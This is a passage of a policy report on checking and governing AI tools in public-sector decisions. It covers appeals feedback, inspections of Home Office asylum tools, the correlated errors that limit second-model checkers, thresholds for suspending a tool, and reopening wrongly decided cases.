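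Appeals can also take so long that the agency has replaced the model by the time a judge rules, and a judge may allow an appeal because of new evidence rather than an earlier mistake. But when a judge identifies an error, the agency should trace it back to the draft. Tuckett found that the Home Office had no regular feedback from tribunal hearings on the quality of the decisions under appeal.

### Inspectors and auditors

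Outside inspectors can discover things that an agency doesn't know or won't admit. The Home Office told Tuckett's inspectors that it was using no streamlined processes for asylum decisions. The inspectors read 102 case files and found that officials had used a streamlined process in 11 of them, often without recording why they had granted asylum, so later reviewers couldn't check those reasons. A sample of 102 files is too small to give a precise error rate. If the rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

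Outside reviews also need to examine accuracy and safeguards, not just productivity. In October 2026 the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, published a case study of Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that takes notes of probation officers' meetings. Its *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* gives the government's estimate that the tool will save 450,000 hours a year and reports staff's view that the notes are better. This is useful evidence on productivity, but staff opinion can't replace comparing the notes with recordings. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined safeguards directly in clinical care. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports the inspector general's finding that poor governance of AI chat tools limited the department's ability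 to monitor errors.

According to the Open Rights Group, no one has independently inspected the Home Office's two asylum tools. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate told WIRED it can't confirm its topics before publishing its annual priorities.

### A second model as checker

A second model could compare every summary with its file overnight, which no team of reviewers could do, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two closely related models from Meta did so 97% of the time on one set of tests. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, so buying the two best models on the market won't solve the problem.

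*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Among comparisons in which at least one model is wrong, it measures how often both give the same wrong answer. This ranged from 2% to 47% in four example pairs, so the choice of the second model matters a great deal. Both studies used tasks that are easier to score than a free-text summary, so an agency has to measure the overlap on its own files.

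Suppose the first model gets 100 drafts wrong and the second model, which checks them, would make the same mistake in 40. The second model will pass those 40, however well it checks the rest. It should therefore list the important facts from the file before it sees the first model's summary. If the list and the summary conflict, a person should look at the file; otherwise, the case should stay in the pool for random human checks.

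### When to correct, restrict or suspend a tool

The agency should decide before the rollout which results will lead it to act. Otherwise, the people who introduced the tool will decide whether a bad result is bad enough to require action. If this had been done for the asylum summaries, the consequence of finding 45 failures among the 203 checked would have been fixed in advance.

One threshold follows from simple arithmetic. If officials make errors in 6% of cases without AI, and 15% of the tool's drafts are wrong, they have to catch at least

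1 − 0.06 / 0.15 = 60%

of the wrong drafts to avoid doing worse than before. Since the airport's planted images gave flattering results, a limit of 70% on planted errors would be safer. The other limits in the table are a matter of judgement.

| Step | When to take it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A fault has a clear cause, and serious errors are no more common than without AI | The agency fixes the fault and repeats its tests |
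| Restrict | Serious errors are at least 2 points more common than without AI, officials catch fewer than 70% of planted errors, or one group of applicants fares worse | Officials stop using the output for refusals or for the affected type of case |
| Suspend | The whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero, or a fault could cost people their income or safety and officials can't reliably spot it | Officials work from the file alone |

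Suppose reviewers check 385 decisions from each group and find 54 serious errors with AI and 39 without. The difference is 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 8.5. This difference could be due to chance, but the agency should restrict the tool while it checks a second sample. If that sample gives the same result, the combined interval runs from 0.6 to 7.1 and the agency should suspend the tool. It should decide in advance how many samples to check, because an agency that tests every month will eventually get a false alarm.

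If officials make more mistakes without the tool than with it, suspending it will also harm applicants, even if its error rate looks alarming. This is another reason to keep a comparison group.

### Reopening cases

Fixing the tool doesn't help people whose cases it has already affected. Magesh and colleagues write that more than 20,000 people were falsely accused of unemployment fraud after the US state of Michigan introduced a model to detect it in 2013, and that some faced fines of up to $100,000. People may have paid a fine or missed the deadline for an appeal long before the agency discovers the fault. The agency should therefore look for the affected cases itself instead of waiting for complaints.

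An agency can single out AI-assisted decisions for review only if its records show where it used AI. FedScoop reports that the VA had no way to identify AI-generated records afterwards to look for safety problems. An agency that doesn't record its use of AI would have to reopen every decision from the period.

Suppose Ms Lind's agency finds that its model tends to leave out email chains. During the affected months the agency refused 2,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly because of this fault. Rereading them all at 72 minutes each would take 2,400 hours. A search for letters with phrases such as "did not ask" finds 300 cases, which include 70 of the 100 and would take 360 hours to reread. To check how many the search missed, reviewers can read a random 200 of the other 1,700. They would expect to find three or four more wrong refusals, which would suggest that about 30 remain. The agency would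 then have to widen the search or reread the rest.

The agency should first review the cases of people who have lost their income or face removal from the country, and it should stop collecting debts or carrying out removals in these cases until the review is finished. An official who has seen neither the AI output nor the first decision should decide each case again. If the official finds that the refusal was wrong, the agency should pay what it owes from the original date. If the official upholds the refusal, the person should get fresh reasons and a new right of appeal. The argument for reopening mistaken approvals is weaker, because the people concerned may have spent the money in good faith, and the law may limit what the agency can reclaim.

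The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend its tools and take "mitigation measures" for affected asylum applicants. The department could start with refusals whose summaries failed the specialists' check, and have someone decide those claims again from the transcript.
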